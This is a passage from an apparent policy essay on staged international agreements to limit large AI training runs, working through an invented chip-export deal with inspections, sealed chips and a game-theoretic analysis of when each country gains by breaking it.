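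- OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is a staged release in which the benefit is permission to build stronger AI.
- Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. These are voluntary commitments with a deadline, not an exchange.
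- Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks during its 2027 presidency of the G20, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Governments have still to negotiate it, so they could add benefits.

### An illustrative agreement

The agreement below and all its numbers are invented. A country called the Supplier controls exports of advanced chips and wants to stop a country called the Recipient from doing training runs above 10²⁵ operations. The Recipient has 200,000 chips, each about as fast as an NVIDIA H100, and wants more computing power for ordinary uses. The two governments create an International Compute Inspectorate to certify each step.

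| Deadline | Recipient's step | Inspectorate's check | Supplier's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | Declares all 200,000 chips | Examines 300 chosen at random | Cloud access equal to 5,000 chips |
| Day 120 | Puts 40,000 chips in sealed storage | Counts every chip | Cloud access rises to 20,000 chips |
| Day 180 | Divides the other 160,000 into 1,250 groups of 128, with only slow connections between groups | Inspects the cables in every building | Licences for 25,600 newer chips, in four batches of 6,400 |

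The Supplier offers cloud access first because it can switch that access off. The cloud companies would also have to keep the chips that provide it in small groups, since 20,000 connected chips could reach the training limit in about two weeks.

Each batch of new chips fills another 50 groups, and the Inspectorate confirms that the chips are installed before the next batch ships. If the Recipient cheats during delivery, it gains at most 6,400 chips beyond those already in place. Even if the new chips are twice as fast, one group would need about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

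**Late inspections.** When the Recipient reports that a step is complete, the Inspectorate has 30 days to certify it or list what is missing. The parties must decide in advance what happens if it does neither. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed US testing framework under which developers could release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. Such a rule is a weak safeguard if the evaluators lack the capacity to finish on time. But a rule that always withholds the benefit would punish the Recipient for the inspectors' delay. Here, cloud access would start automatically after 30 days without a response, and the Supplier could end it if inspectors later found something missing. The Supplier would ship chips only after the Inspectorate had certified the step.

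**Partial completion.** If the Recipient seals at least 80% of the 40,000 chips by day 120, it gets a matching percentage of the additional cloud access and another 30 days to finish. For example, if it seals 36,000 chips (90%), it gets access to the equivalent of 13,500 of the additional 15,000 chips. If it seals fewer than 80%, it gets no additional access.

The Recipient should get no partial credit for dividing the chips into groups. If it finished 95% of this work, it could still connect the remaining 8,000 chips to each other and use them to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 36 days.

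### Who gains by stopping?

Suppose the Recipient loses 1, 2 and 3 from its three steps, and the Supplier gains 2, 3 and 5 from them. The Supplier loses 1, 2 and 3 from its three releases, and the Recipient gains 2, 3 and 5 from them. After the exchange, the Supplier gains another 6 from the Recipient's continued restraint, and the Recipient gains another 4 from continued cloud access and spare parts.

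| Moment | Who could stop | Gain from stopping | Loss from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips declared | Supplier | 1 | 9 |
| First cloud access delivered | Recipient | 0, since it cannot take back the declaration | 7 |
| Chips sealed | Supplier | 2 | 8 |
| More cloud access delivered | Recipient | 2, by unsealing the chips | 6 |
| Chips divided into groups | Supplier | 3 | 6 |
| All new chips delivered | Recipient | 5, by unsealing and reconnecting its chips | 4 |

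A party that breaks the agreement loses its net gain from the remaining stages plus its continuing benefit. The agreement holds until the last batch of chips arrives, when the Recipient gains by breaking it. The Supplier can foresee this and has no reason to send that batch, so the last stage fails, and the earlier stages then fail in turn, from last to first.

The Supplier could fix this by adding a yearly licence for newer chips, which it renews only if the Inspectorate confirms that the limits still hold. If the licence is worth 2 to the Recipient and costs the Supplier 1, the Recipient would lose 6 by cheating and gain only 5. The Supplier's continuing benefit would fall to 5, still more than the 3 it could save by withholding the new chips.

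The margin is thin. If there is a one-in-four chance that a new government in the Supplier's country will cancel the benefits even if the Recipient complies, the Recipient's expected loss from cheating falls to 4.5. That is less than the 5 it could recover by reconnecting its chips, so it again gains by cheating. The parties could respond by destroying the fast network switches instead of storing them. If this reduced what the Recipient could recover to 4, it would again do better by complying. But it would also lose more if the Supplier broke its word, a risk Iran took when it gave up the Arak reactor's core vessel.

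### Four problems from the Iranian case

A government with smuggled chips has good reason to leave them off its declaration, because the serial numbers could expose its suppliers to prosecution. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At about one kilowatt per H100, that is the power demand of roughly 1.5 million H100s. Data centre operators may also hesitate to open their records, because in the November rule BIS made what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of the operators' earlier dealings with Chinese customers.

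The agreement could include a single period in which the Recipient may declare any chip without explaining how it was acquired, and the Supplier promises not to use the declarations for prosecutions. After that period, any undeclared chip that inspectors find would be a breach. The Supplier would give up some criminal cases, which its prosecutors would dislike, but it would start with a much more accurate count of the Recipient's chips.

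Issuing a licence should not be enough to complete the Supplier's part, because companies may still not deliver the promised relief. The Inspectorate could count the chips that arrive and test whether the Recipient can use the promised cloud capacity. The Supplier's government could buy that capacity before day 60 and pass it on to the Recipient, so that no cloud company has to decide whether dealing with the Recipient is worth the legal risk. If a delivery is more than 30 days late, the Recipient may postpone its next step without being in breach.

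Some waivers will be reasonable, such as leaving broken chips out of the count. The parties should publish each waiver, with the number of chips involved, before the release of benefits it affects, and the Inspectorate should attach a list of the waivers to its certificate. The Commerce Department's unpublished requirements for G42 and Humain would not meet this standard.

**A change of government.** US chip policy has changed direction several times in two years. The Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China. By December Congress was close to barring sales to China of the newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

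A form of escrow might help. The Supplier could send the 25,600 chips to a data centre in a neutral country before the Recipient rewires its own. The operator would forward each batch only when the Inspectorate approved it. A later government of the Supplier would find it harder to stop chips that had already left the country. But US export rules also cover transfers between foreign countries, so the Supplier would have to authorise the onward shipments in advance, and its legislature could still change the law.

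### Objections

Two countries of equal strength may have little to withhold from each other. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200. A country that can make or smuggle enough chips will not accept inspections to buy more. If Congress bars Blackwell sales, the president may also be unable to offer China the chips it wants most.

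The United States and China would probably have to exchange restraint for restraint. For example, each could seal the same number of chips in the same week, and each would benefit from the other's step. The design above is a much better fit for a country that depends on foreign chips, such as one of the Gulf states. Even there, the Supplier must want the limits enough to offer chips that it could otherwise sell for money or investment.

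The Supplier also cannot easily recall chips it has delivered. Delivering them in small batches limits what it could lose if the Recipient breaks the agreement, and keeping the chips in its own data centres and renting out capacity avoids that loss. But a Recipient that relies entirely on rented capacity can lose all of it at once, so it will want some chips on its own territory. The parties could choose a mix of delivered chips and rented capacity that gives each a similar amount to lose.

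AI may also advance faster than the timetable. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, about 7 × 10²⁴ operations will achieve by day 180 what took 10²⁵ on the first day, so each stage would need a lower limit than the one before. Legislators have been slower, as Rehman (2026) shows in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the bill provides for "periodic" rather than random audits.

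A worse flaw in the invented timetable is that the Recipient could train the model it wanted before accepting the limits. Until it divides its chips into groups, 160,000 connected chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in less than two days. The parties should therefore start rewiring the chips into groups on the first day, building by building, even though the Recipient would want more cloud access in return.

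The parties could instead wait for better technology. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Or they could start with slow connections between groups and add the devices once the devices worked.
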